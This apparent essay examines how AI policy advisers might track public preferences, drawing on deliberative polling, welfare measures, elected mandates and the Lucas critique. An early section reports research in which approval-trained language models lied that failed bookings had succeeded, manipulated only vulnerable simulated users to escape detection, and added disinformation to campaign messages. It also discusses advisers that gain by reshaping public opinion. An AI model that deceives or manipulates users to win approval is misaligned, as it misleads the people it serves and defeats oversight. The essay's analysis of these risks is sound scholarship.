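In these persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade. An AI adviser with an incentive to influence the public would have to learn, without being told, that changing people's minds improves its score. The concern that AI systems might learn this began with recommender systems. By 2022, simulations had shown these systems learning to shift users' tastes in ways that made them easier to satisfy.

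Language models have since learned similar behavior in simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on approval ratings from simulated users. In one task, users asked it to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In those cases it took the same shortcut as the health campaign, reducing demand for something it couldn't deliver.

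When only 2% of the users in a simulated therapy setting were easy to manipulate, the model learned to target them and behave normally with everyone else. An official who tested such a system on typical citizens would probably miss the problem. Additional safety training and filtering helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Competition for votes can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained small models to write campaign messages that simulated voters preferred. After one kind of training, a Llama model won 54.9% of contests against its original version. The share of its messages containing disinformation also rose, from 5.1% to 6.4%, even though the model had instructions to stay truthful.

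Developers have also experimented with training models on approval from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to earn more of the "Love" reactions that people give to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. If such a system changed what its users wanted, higher approval would not show that it was serving them better. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually leads users to adopt its own objectives and then appears to be doing what they want.

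None of this is evidence that a deployed policy adviser has learned to change public opinion. Consult only sorts comments, and most prototypes that draft policies never observe how real people react to those policies. The risk is greater for a future adviser that developers train repeatedly on the opinions its recommendations produce. Officials could create a weaker version of the incentive without training, by keeping whichever adviser's recommendations led to the best poll results.

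### Which influence is legitimate

Governments openly try to change what people want. Schools teach tolerance and encourage civic participation, and public health agencies discourage smoking. Governments also cannot avoid some influence, because living under a policy affects what people want even when no one planned it. An adviser that preserved existing preferences at all costs would prevent people from learning through experience.

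Publishing evidence about a policy is one of the least controversial ways to influence opinion. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 36 studies. On average, if support started at 50%, evidence that a policy worked would raise it to 54%, and evidence that it failed would lower it to 44%. A government that publishes both kinds of evidence helps people judge for themselves, but an AI adviser rewarded for approval has a reason to publicize only the successes, which could mislead people even if everything it said were true.

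People are also poor at noticing when an AI makes false statements. In the comparison with expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people thought the persuader had lied.

Telling people that an AI wrote a message gives them information they may be entitled to, but it doesn't seem to make the message less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved views on policy by nearly 10 points out of 100, and an AI label made no significant difference. Disclosing who controls the AI may matter more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that an AI was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

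Kanwal and Tran propose "constructive alignment", which accepts that AI systems will influence preferences and tries to govern how they do it. The AI would aim at an estimate of people's well-being, within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create lasting conflict between people's immediate wants, goals, identities and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** people looking back should not wish that events had gone differently.
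- **Bounded influence:** it should not move preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence is the most direct limit on an influence incentive. At each step, designers compare the preferences they expect with the AI to those they expect under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. In policy terms, let x be the distance between the two ideal levels of spending in a given year. The limit has two parts:

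x ≤ yearly maximum

sum of x over all years ≤ total budget

Suppose the public's ideal would stay at 100 billion under the baseline, but the adviser's campaign permanently lowers it to 98 billion. The distance is then 2 billion every year, so with a total budget of 10 billion, the plan is acceptable over five years but breaks the limit in the sixth, even though people changed their minds only once. Over a long enough period, the rule would forbid any permanent change, including one that people welcomed. The yearly maximum also limits the distance from the baseline, not the speed of change as Kanwal and Tran describe it, so a sudden shift of 2 billion counts the same as a gradual one.

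The other limits have weaknesses too. Reflective endorsement relies on people's later preferences, which the adviser may have shaped. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the man who becomes a conspiracy theorist would approve of what the AI had done to him. Epistemic integrity could prevent false claims, but by design it does not cover moral disagreements, and many policy disputes are moral.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention can protect preferences formed by discrimination or addiction. They leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how large the influence budget should be. They also say the problem becomes harder when many people influence one another, as in politics.

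Elections are supposed to let citizens control a democratic government, but a government that sets its own adviser's influence budget decides how far it may change the minds of the voters who will judge it. In Stockholm, residents knew about the congestion charge trial and could vote against the charge afterwards. An adviser that quietly chose the dates, questions and messages most likely to produce a yes vote would have made that vote a weaker check on the government, even if every voter was content with the result.

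## Informed preferences, welfare and fair procedure as targets

Survey answers are an awkward target for an adviser because they change after a policy takes effect, and the adviser may gain by changing them itself. Its designers could instead have it aim for what people would want if they had studied and discussed an issue, for people's welfare regardless of their opinions, or for goals that elected bodies set. These targets depend less on day-to-day opinion, but they give other people power over the result, such as those who write the briefing materials or decide how to measure welfare.

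### What people want after deliberation

One survey answer or vote among millions hardly affects the outcome, so most people have little reason to study a policy in detail. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think if they did. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials and bring them together, usually for a long weekend. Participants discuss proposals in small groups with trained moderators, and they question experts who hold different views. At the end they take the survey again in private, without having to reach an agreement. When possible, a control group takes the survey both times but does not join the discussions.

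*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019 to deliberate. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for DACA, a program that protects people brought to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. The 844 people in the control group hardly changed their views. Deliberation also moved some opinions to the right. Support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 54% to 39%, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*.

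Participants also learned basic facts. Siu reports in *Deliberative Polling on Immigration* that the share who knew roughly how many undocumented immigrants live in the United States rose from 21% to 74%.

The result depends on what the organizers show people. The immigration panel in Dallas had three experts, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, the Hoover Institution and America's Voice, which campaigns for immigrants. None came from a group that campaigns for less immigration. A committee whose members held opposing views had checked the briefing materials, so the choice of experts doesn't prove bias, but a different panel might have moved opinion less. An AI adviser that wrote the briefings and picked the experts would have the same power over the result, and it would have a reason to misuse that power if its score depended on the participants' answers.

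The shifts in opinion that deliberation produces also fade. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants again for *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* and scored their answers from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but rose back to 4.01 ten months later. Comparison with the control group suggested almost no lasting effect on policy views.

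The researchers reply that this does not matter for public consultation, which needs people's judgment while the arguments are fresh. That is a fair answer for advising a government once. An adviser that targeted deliberated opinion would face a further difficulty, because the millions of people living under its policies would never have attended the weekend and would judge the policies, and the government, by their ordinary opinions.

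It is harder to say whether views formed through deliberation also change once a government enacts a policy. A good test would need deliberative polls before and after enactment, with the same questions and similar participants. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025) describes the nearest comparison, a second event held in Pennsylvania in June 2025, after Donald Trump had sharply tightened immigration enforcement.

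| Share in favor | 2019, before | 2019, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 37% | 22% | About 43% | About 43% |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 45% | 25% | Not reported | 45% |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 60% | 80% | 25% | 50% |
| Protect DACA recipients | 65% | 79% | 45% | 56% |

After deliberating, the Pennsylvanians were more restrictive on every proposal than the national group had been in 2019. A thermostatic response to Trump's crackdown would have pushed opinion the other way. But only 175 people deliberated in 2025, all from one state, and some questions were worded differently. The 2019 question about low-skilled workers, for example, mentioned "industries that need them". These differences could explain much of the gap, so the comparison cannot show how deliberated opinion reacts to policy.

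Informed people might react more strongly to policy, as better-educated Americans did to social spending in Wlezien's study. Participants who learn that the government has just doubled the number of visas are less likely to ask for another increase than people who haven't heard. Deliberation may make the public's ideal level more stable, but whether people want more or less than the current level will still depend on what that level is. Organizers would do better to ask how many visas the country should issue each year than whether it should issue more.

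Deliberation also cannot replace experience. A well-run weekend of deliberation in Stockholm in 2005 could have taught residents what traffic engineers expected from a congestion charge, but not what it would be like to live with one.

Because deliberative polls are expensive, developers may be tempted to simulate them. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this with six language models playing South Korean citizens. In discussions run with the main model, 35% to 50% of agents changed position over three rounds, which looked like real deliberation. But in five of the six models, groups' final positions were nearly the same on average even when the agents could not see one another's arguments. Agents based on real people's survey records also failed to reproduce either the starting opinions or the opinion changes in a 2017 deliberative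 poll about two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments that officials may have missed.

### Welfare and adaptive preferences

People can also be well informed and still want too little, because they have adjusted to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Elster meant that people come to want less without noticing, rather than by deliberately deciding to.

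Elster also suggested a way to tell learning from adaptation. Someone who moves to a city and discovers its advantages will still prefer it after returning to the countryside, while someone who has only adapted to the city will adapt back. A rough version of this test took place in Stockholm, where the congestion charge trial ended in July 2006 and the city's voters chose about seven weeks later to bring the charge back. The share in favor was the same as in a survey during the trial, which suggests that people had learned something and were not simply accepting whatever was in place. But seven weeks may have been too short for people to adapt back, and voters knew the charge might return.

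The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue that contentment is a poor measure of well-being. *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen's explanation was that the widows had come to expect very little.

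In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a desert region of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government program encouraged them to see it as unjust. An AI policy adviser that surveyed them before the program might have found little demand for clean water and recommended spending the money elsewhere. The program changed what the women wanted, so an adviser forbidden to influence preferences could not have recommended it either.

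Economists face a related problem because they often value a policy by what people would pay to have it or avoid it, which assumes that tastes stay the same. Suppose a city's residents would together pay 30 million a year to avoid a road charge, but after living with it would pay 20 million a year to keep it. By this method, the charge is worth −30 million a year if economists ask residents before it is introduced, and +20 million a year if they ask after residents have lived with it.

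In 1971 the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed a way to compare situations when tastes depend on past experience. One situation counts as better than another in the long run if people can move from the second to the first through a series of steps, approving of each one at the time. Suppose the health spending people want is always halfway between current spending and 100 billion. If spending is 80 billion, they approve a rise to 90, then to 95, and so on toward 100. If it is 120 billion, they approve a cut to 110, then to 105, and so on. By this standard, spending of 100 billion is best from either starting point.

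The method does not help with the road charge. People without the charge reject it, and people used to it reject its removal, so neither change has approval. To decide whether to have the charge, an adviser needs a standard that doesn't come from people's current tastes.

An adviser that targets welfare could use measures such as life expectancy, household income or exposure to air pollution. If a policy reduces asthma, that benefit is the same whether people support the policy or resent it. The adviser would have no need to react when public demand for more spending falls after spending rises, and it could gain nothing by persuading people to expect less.

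Life satisfaction is a less secure target, because people report it themselves and can adapt to bad conditions. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* points out that the steps on a seven-point rating scale may not be equal, and that people may understand the labels differently. An adviser that adds up such ratings treats a move from 2 to 3 as worth the same as a move from 6 to 7, no matter who gives the ratings.

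Even with perfect measurements, someone must decide which measures count and how much. Suppose higher immigration would raise the average income of current residents by 1%, lower the pay of the poorest tenth by 1% and double the migrants' incomes. Three advisers could all have the facts right and still disagree about whether to allow it. An adviser that maximizes residents' average income will recommend it, one that gives priority to the poorest residents will not, and one that counts migrants equally will recommend it strongly.

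This is the most serious objection to a welfare target, because designers face the disagreement they hoped to avoid when they set the weights. *Deep mechanism design* raises a similar concern about AI trained to satisfy a group. Researchers have to choose whose preferences to include and how to combine them, and simple majority rule can override legitimate minority views. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten things that every person should be able to do or be, such as live in good health, but kept it general so that citizens, legislatures and courts could work out the details.

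### Leaving the decision to elected bodies

An adviser could also leave those choices to elected officials and follow no measure of opinion. If a legislature votes to spend 5 billion on shortening hospital waiting times, the adviser looks for the best way to spend the money. If the next survey shows that fewer people want more health spending, the adviser changes nothing. Voters who dislike the results can elect someone else.

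The legislators still have to decide how closely to follow the public. Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who vote as their constituents wish, and trustees, who use their own judgment. Edmund Burke gave the best-known defense of trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He withdrew from the 1780 election in Bristol when it became clear that he would lose.

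In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models play both roles for 100 fictional American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote on a proposal. As a trustee, it estimated how a yes or no vote would affect that person's interests over time, then chose the option with the higher total.

| Proposal | Support as delegate | Support as trustee, with most weight on the long term |
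|---|---|---|
| Restrict carbon emissions | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Increase immigration | 59% | 92% |

The trustee moved toward a strong expert consensus on carbon emissions. On immigration, where there was no such consensus, it moved toward the model's default answer, the one it gave when not told whom to represent. The same happened across the other contested proposals. With Claude Sonnet, for example, 72% of trustee votes matched the model's defaults, compared with 57% of delegate votes. These models are now old, and newer ones may have different defaults. But an adviser asked to judge people's long-term interests could still present its own political leanings as a finding about their welfare, and unlike Burke, it would not have to stand for election.

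An adviser that serves a legislature avoids this role only if officials treat its output as advice. In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) distinguish two uses of AI that predicts what the public wants. As an epistemic tool, it gives officials evidence they can use to anticipate objections, check whether a policy is as acceptable as they believe, and justify it. As part of the procedure, its predictions help determine the decision. They also distinguish predictions about groups from predictions about individuals, and predictions of preferences from inferences about the values behind them. They argue that AI can support policymaking in the ways they propose, and that the main worries about it are legitimate but manageable.

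If an AI predicts that 34% of residents will support a congestion charge, officials who use the prediction as evidence can ask whether support might rise after a trial. If a proposal needs a predicted majority to pass, the charge fails automatically. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a more ambitious version, in which AI helps people vote on hundreds of ballot measures or acts for them. In that system, an error in predicting someone's preferences would become an error in the vote.

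Another objection to such systems does not depend on their accuracy. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* argues that a self-governing society must authorize certain decisions itself. AI could still help write policy, but a society that delegated these decisions would lose some of its autonomy, even if the policy was exactly what its members wanted. Many people seem to hold a similar view. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,040 people in several countries, respondents wanted AI to help them take part in civic life and were generally unsure about AI that makes decisions for them.

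The main objection to relying on elected bodies is that they may represent the public badly. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*, argues that American officials do not respond to what most citizens want and need, yet win re-election at very high rates. Ross attributes this partly to how little voters know about what their representatives have done. An AI adviser that faithfully served such officials would make them more effective but no more responsive to the public. It would also serve each new government in turn, so policy could still swing when power changed hands between parties.

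### Asking the public for objectives

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) propose asking the public what it wants and having experts, or eventually AI, work out how to achieve it. They argue that people's opinions of a policy mix what they want to happen with predictions about what the policy will do. Two people may both want less traffic but disagree about a road charge because only one of them expects it to work.

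They tested the method on how chatbots should respond to questions about mental health. For each of three types of question, the process went as follows:

1. About 300 Americans discussed the issue online, and a language model turned widely shared views into draft objectives.
2. Seven mental health experts improved the drafts.
3. About 300 people voted on the new versions.
4. The researchers kept objectives that had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group they checked, such as each age group and party.
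5. Experts wrote rules for the chatbot and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.

The objectives included outcomes to seek or avoid and values that limit how a chatbot may pursue its goals. Overall support for the final sets ranged from 96% to 98%. An earlier project, described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), asked people to vote on complete chatbot policies, which received 75% to 81% support.

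Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people no longer had to agree about the effects of a policy. That is plausible, but support may also have risen because the process discarded unpopular objectives and because it is easier to agree with a general aim than a detailed policy. The disagreement may have moved to the next step, where experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt an objective. A rule's score was the share of experts who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt. The average was 0.35, which could mean, for instance, that 45% expected a rule to help, 10% expected it to hurt and the rest expected no effect.

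The software can also affect the result. The discussions took place on Remesh, a platform where each person votes on only a small share of the comments and an algorithm estimates the missing votes. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) warn that such estimates can strengthen, weaken or reorder patterns of support, and that accuracy alone is not enough to judge them.

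For an AI policy adviser, the method's main attraction is that objectives might be steadier than opinions about policy. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, Nelson argues that "public values", the goals that almost everyone in a society shares, change slowly, while opinions about new technologies may change quickly. In a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, over 90% supported values such as freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety. But one survey cannot show that a value is stable, and *Chain of Alignment* measured support only once.

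Opinion on immigration gives some indirect evidence. In Gallup's polls from 2024 to 2026, the share of Americans who called immigration good for the country changed only about a third as much as the share who wanted immigration reduced. However, a general view of immigration is not quite an objective.

Priorities among objectives can change even when the objectives themselves do not. Suppose someone cares about order at the border and about employers being able to find workers, each scored out of 100, and their satisfaction with immigration policy is

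satisfaction = √order + √workers

If order is 25 and workers is 81, one more point of order adds about 0.10 to satisfaction, while one more point for workers adds about 0.06. The person will call border order the more urgent problem. After a crackdown, order is 81 and workers is 49, so one more point adds about 0.06 for order and 0.07 for workers, and the person will call finding workers more urgent. Asking people in a survey which objective matters most right now will therefore produce a thermostatic response even though the formula hasn't changed. To avoid this, an adviser would have to ask how much of one objective people would give up for another at stated levels of both.

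Broad objectives also leave many decisions open. Public Pulse's *Deportation Policies*, a Stanford review of 51 surveys, finds that Americans support deporting undocumented immigrants in general, but oppose or hesitate over deporting people who have families, are settled in the country or came as children. An adviser that asked only about the general aim would miss people's objections to the most likely consequences of pursuing it.

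The objectives are also tied to a particular time. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines a person's will as their final considered judgments about possible futures, and labels it with the time at which the person holds it. If those judgments change after a policy begins, officials must still decide when to ask people again.

### Immigration after a sharp policy change

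An adviser that followed the answers to Gallup's immigration question would have recommended restrictions in June 2024, but would have had much less reason to a year later, during Trump's crackdown. The alternative targets would have led to different advice in 2025.

| Target | What the adviser would use | Likely advice in mid-2025 | Who has the most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | The Pennsylvania deliberative poll | Protect DACA recipients; no majority for admitting fewer refugees; an even split on more low-skilled visas | Organizers who choose the questions, briefings and experts |
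| Welfare | Effects on incomes, prices, safety and migrants' lives | Depends on the weights and on whether migrants count | Whoever sets the weights |
| Elected decisions | Current law and the government's stated goals | Find effective and lawful ways to carry out the restrictions | Voters and the officials they elected |

The deliberative poll supports more specific advice than Gallup's question does, because it separates refugees, workers and people who came as children. *Americans' Views on Immigration* (Goldberg, Woodworth and Owens, 2026) confirms that many Americans make such distinctions. But support for more low-skilled visas rose from 25% to 50% over the weekend, so the advice depends on whether officials trust the answers people gave before deliberating or after. A government that followed the later answers would have to defend the policy to a public that mostly held the earlier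 view.

A welfare target would shift attention to consequences that opinion surveys often leave out. In *New poll*, Morris cites an estimate by FWD.us, an advocacy group that favors immigration, that food prices would rise by 14.5% if the country deported a million workers a year, let work permits lapse and admitted fewer legal immigrants. Even if this estimate is right, people differ in how they weigh food prices against deportations. When Morris asked voters to choose between continuing deportations and pausing them to lower prices, 68% of those under 30 chose lower prices and 21% chose deportations. Among seniors, 45% chose lower prices and 46% chose deportations. An adviser could calculate the effect on prices, but it would have no neutral way to choose between the two groups' priorities.

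An adviser that followed elected decisions would give the steadiest advice between elections. According to PRRI's *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration* (2026), 48% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of immigration in March 2025, and 35% viewed it favorably a year later. The adviser would not have changed its advice, because the president who had campaigned on the policy was still in office. Supporters of this target would say it was respecting an election, while critics would say it was ignoring a clear warning.

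It isn't obvious which elected branch of government such an adviser should serve. Trump imposed much of the crackdown by executive action, as Joe Biden had imposed new limits on asylum the year before. If the adviser serves the president, its goals can change the day a new president takes office. If it serves Congress, it may have to work from decades-old immigration laws and advise against measures the president wants.

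A government can combine the targets. Congress could set a range for annual immigration, decide how much weight to give wages, prices and migrants' interests, and require a deliberative poll before changing either the range or the weights. An AI adviser could then recommend a level within the range and report the expected effects. This would reduce swings only if each party left the range in place after winning an election.

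## Estimating the public's reaction and limiting overcorrection

Even an adviser that works within limits set by a legislature has to predict how strongly people will react to a policy change. That reaction is hard to separate from changes in the public's ideal level, which researchers rarely observe.

### Finding out what people would have wanted anyway

The usual method relies on a stand-in for the ideal, such as the size of the economy. How much the stand-in affects the results varies. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found no thermostatic response without theirs, but when Wlezien dropped the stand-in for ideal social spending, the estimated effect of a 1% rise shrank only from −0.18 to −0.15 points. Stand-ins can also stop working. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the last year in Wlezien's data, so anyone using the defense equation today would need a new measure of foreign threats.

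Pollsters can avoid stand-ins by asking people for a level, for example how much the country should spend on health if taxes changed to match. Most people don't know the current figure, and telling them tends to pull their answers toward it. A survey can measure this pull by showing half the respondents last year's figure and the other half this year's. Suppose health spending has risen from 80 billion to 90 billion, and the two groups' average answers are 98 billion and 101 billion respectively. An adviser should then expect answers to rise by about 3 billion just because the number in the question went up by 10 billion.

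A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, shows who changed their mind but not what they would have thought without the policy. That can be estimated by introducing the policy in some places before others. Suppose ten cities start a road charge this year and ten more will start next year. Support rises from 40% to 52% in the first group and from 40% to 45% in the second. Living with the charge then accounts for about 7 points of the rise, if officials did not start with the cities where opinion was already improving. A randomized pilot avoids this problem because the first cities are chosen by lot.

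Neither design captures a reaction to national news, which reaches every city at once. A pilot's results also may not apply elsewhere. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) point out in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* that research using randomized trials to choose policies commonly assumes that such results do.

Detecting small reactions requires large surveys. If 55% of people say "too little" and 15% say "too much", the difference in net support between two separate surveys of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of about 6 points. To have a good chance of detecting a fall of 2.4 points, the amount that $100 billion of extra social spending produced, each survey would need almost 15,000 people.

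### A forecast for defense spending

In Wlezien's defense equation, each 1% rise in defense appropriations after inflation lowers net support for more spending by 2.70 points. If Congress raises appropriations by 5% after inflation and Americans' feelings about the Soviet Union stay the same, the forecast is that net support will be 13.5 points lower than if appropriations had not risen. Uncertainty in the estimate gives a range of about 9 to 18 points. The forecast changes little with the years studied, and is 12.3 points without 1981 and 1982 and 11.3 points if the data start in 1974.

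A pollster would see a much smaller fall, because of the equation's upward drift of 11.5 points a year:

change in net support = 11.5 − 2.70 × percentage growth in appropriations

| Growth in appropriations | Change in net support |
|---|---|
| −5% | +25 points |
| 0% | +11.5 points |
| 4.3% | None |
| 5% | −2 points |
| 8% | −10 points |

Suppose net support for increasing defense spending is 30 points, and Congress raises appropriations by 8%. Net support falls to 20. An adviser that ignores the public's reaction will conclude that people have turned against defense spending, and might recommend a 5% cut. If Congress makes the cut, net support will rise to 45, and the adviser will find strong demand for an increase.

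In fact the public still wanted more spending when net support was 20, and its ideal level had not fallen. The adviser could have checked this by adding back the effect of the spending:

change in the ideal, in points = change in net support + 2.70 × percentage growth

This gives −10 + 21.6, or about 11.5 points, which is the usual upward drift.

A forecast for a single year is much less certain than the estimated reaction. The equation's typical error was about 7 points, so net support could easily end up 15 points above or below the forecast. After a 5% rise in appropriations, it would not be surprising if net support fell by 17 points or rose by 13. An adviser that changed its estimate substantially after every survey would mostly be responding to these errors.

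### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may change when the government adopts another. For example, high inflation often went with low unemployment in past data, partly because businesses mistook a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products. If a government creates inflation to reduce unemployment, unemployment stops falling once businesses come to expect the inflation and no longer make that mistake.

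Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, apply the argument to any statistical model of how people respond to policy. In their example, a fuel tax leads people to buy less fuel because it costs more, but it could also make them worry about the economy and save more, or care more about the environment. Anger about the tax could also spread until people organize a boycott. In all three cases, fuel use would fall by more than past responses to prices would suggest.

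The public's reaction to spending could also change once an AI adviser relied on that reaction. Wlezien's estimate comes from years when Congress debated the defense budget in public and the news media covered the result. Suppose, ignoring the upward drift, that net support is 27 points and people want a 10% increase. The adviser divides 27 by 2.70 and correctly recommends 10%. But the government makes the increase through routine adjustments that get little coverage, so each 1% increase lowers net support by only 0.5 points. Net support is still 22 points, and the adviser recommends another 8%. If this continues, the increases will eventually add up to 54%.

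Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites a 2005 study that found it had "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy. An earlier study warned that a standard test could not detect the problem in small samples. Another found that some models that include people's expectations may be less stable than simpler models without them.

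An adviser that succeeds in matching policy to public preferences can also hide the public reaction it relies on. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* discusses the view that the link between inflation and unemployment seemed to weaken because central banks had changed how they responded to inflation. Similarly, if an adviser always kept spending at the public's ideal level, net support for more spending would stay near zero even as spending changed. Anyone who analyzed those data would wrongly conclude that the public does not react.

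*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) argues that Lucas overstated the problem by treating it as unsolvable in principle. One practical solution is for the government to vary spending slightly at random, for instance by giving some districts 1% more than the adviser recommends and others 1% less. Comparing these districts would show how people react to local spending, even when the adviser is doing well. But the government would be treating some districts worse than others for the sake of research, and the reaction to a 1% difference may be too small to measure.

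Kitagawa and Martinalli note that relying on past relationships is more reasonable for modest changes over short periods. An adviser should also check regularly whether the public's reaction has changed. Statistical tests for such changes exist, but *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) warns that a test may signal a change at one date when it happened at another. With one survey a year, detecting a change could also take many years.

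### Whose preferences policy seems to follow

An adviser could also draw the wrong conclusion about whose preferences influence policy. The political scientist Martin Gilens concluded that American policy largely ignores low- and middle-income people when they disagree with the affluent, and more than 8,250 academic works have cited his research. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) attributes Gilens's result to the choice of data.

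Gilens collected polls on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years. Because rich and poor people agreed on most of them, he focused on policies where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This focus can mislead, as an invented example shows.

| Who supports the policy more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share of such policies adopted |
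|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Within each pair of rows, policies with more support from the poor pass more often. But if a researcher combines all four rows, the adoption rate averages 40% whether support among the poor is 30%, 50% or 70%, so the poor appear to have no influence. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

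Enns tested the explanation with 1,000 simulated datasets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, set at 0.164 on the statistical model's scale. Gilens's method produced estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 it gives with the real data. When Enns adjusted for the higher pass rate of policies the affluent prefer, the estimates from the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

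This does not prove that the two groups have equal influence. A government that listens only to the rich could also produce the rows in the table, because adoption rises with support among the rich in exactly the same way throughout. Enns found this problem in the real data too. In simulations where only the affluent had influence, a corrected analysis still showed the poor having some influence, because the two groups' preferences are so similar. In many of the world's richer countries, Käppner, Joosten and colleagues found some evidence that policy responds less to poor citizens than to others, but no consistent advantage for the affluent over the middle class.

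An adviser trained on Gilens's selection of policies could learn to ignore poorer people's answers. Auditors can test for this more directly than they could with a legislature. They can change only the poorer respondents' answers, rerun the adviser and see whether its recommendation changes.

### Taking smaller steps

When the estimated reaction is uncertain, an adviser can reduce its step in proportion to the uncertainty. Economists have studied this rule since the 1960s. For one policy and one goal, it is

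smaller step = full step × estimate² / (estimate² + standard error²)

The table applies it to Wlezien's estimates, leaving out the upward drift. In each case the adviser's goal is to lower net support by 10 points.

| Budget | Effect of a 1% rise, in points (standard error) | Full step | Smaller step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | −2.70 (0.41) | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Welfare | −0.14 (0.06) | 71% | 60% |
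| Health | −0.06 (0.13) | 167% | 29% |
| Environment | −0.01 (0.08) | 1,000% | 15% |

The rule hardly changes the defense recommendation, because the estimate is precise. It prevents an absurd recommendation for the environment, where the full step is enormous because the estimated reaction is close to zero, which could easily be due to chance. But even the smaller steps for social programs are far too large to base on a survey, so an adviser shouldn't try to control net support for each of these programs by adjusting that program's budget.

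Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, tested the rule on American interest rates, where it reduced each step to about 71% of its full size. In 10,000 simulated sets of data, the smaller and full steps usually did about equally well, but full steps occasionally led to very large losses. Full steps were also more likely, often about twice as likely, to leave the economy worse off than doing nothing. With a single policy instrument, the expected loss from smaller steps was never more than about 10% above the loss from doing nothing. An AI policy adviser also has to act on an uncertain estimate, though public opinion may not behave like inflation.

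Montiel Olea and colleagues also found that bias in an estimate can do more harm than random error. If a policy is nearly useless but a biased estimate makes it look effective, the government will act too strongly. An adviser should therefore be cautious about replacing a small survey of real people with thousands of simulated respondents, whose errors tend to point in the same direction.

Smaller steps have drawbacks. They prolong a policy that people dislike and give people more time to get used to it. They may also attract so little attention that the public's reaction does not show up in surveys.

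### Averaging, waiting and ignoring small gaps

Averaging several surveys keeps an adviser from overreacting to one unusual result. The table applies a three-year average to Gallup's immigration question.

| Year | Want immigration decreased | Average of the latest three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41% | 37% |
| 2024 | 55% | 45% |
| 2025 | 30% | 42% |
| 2026 | 29% | 38% |

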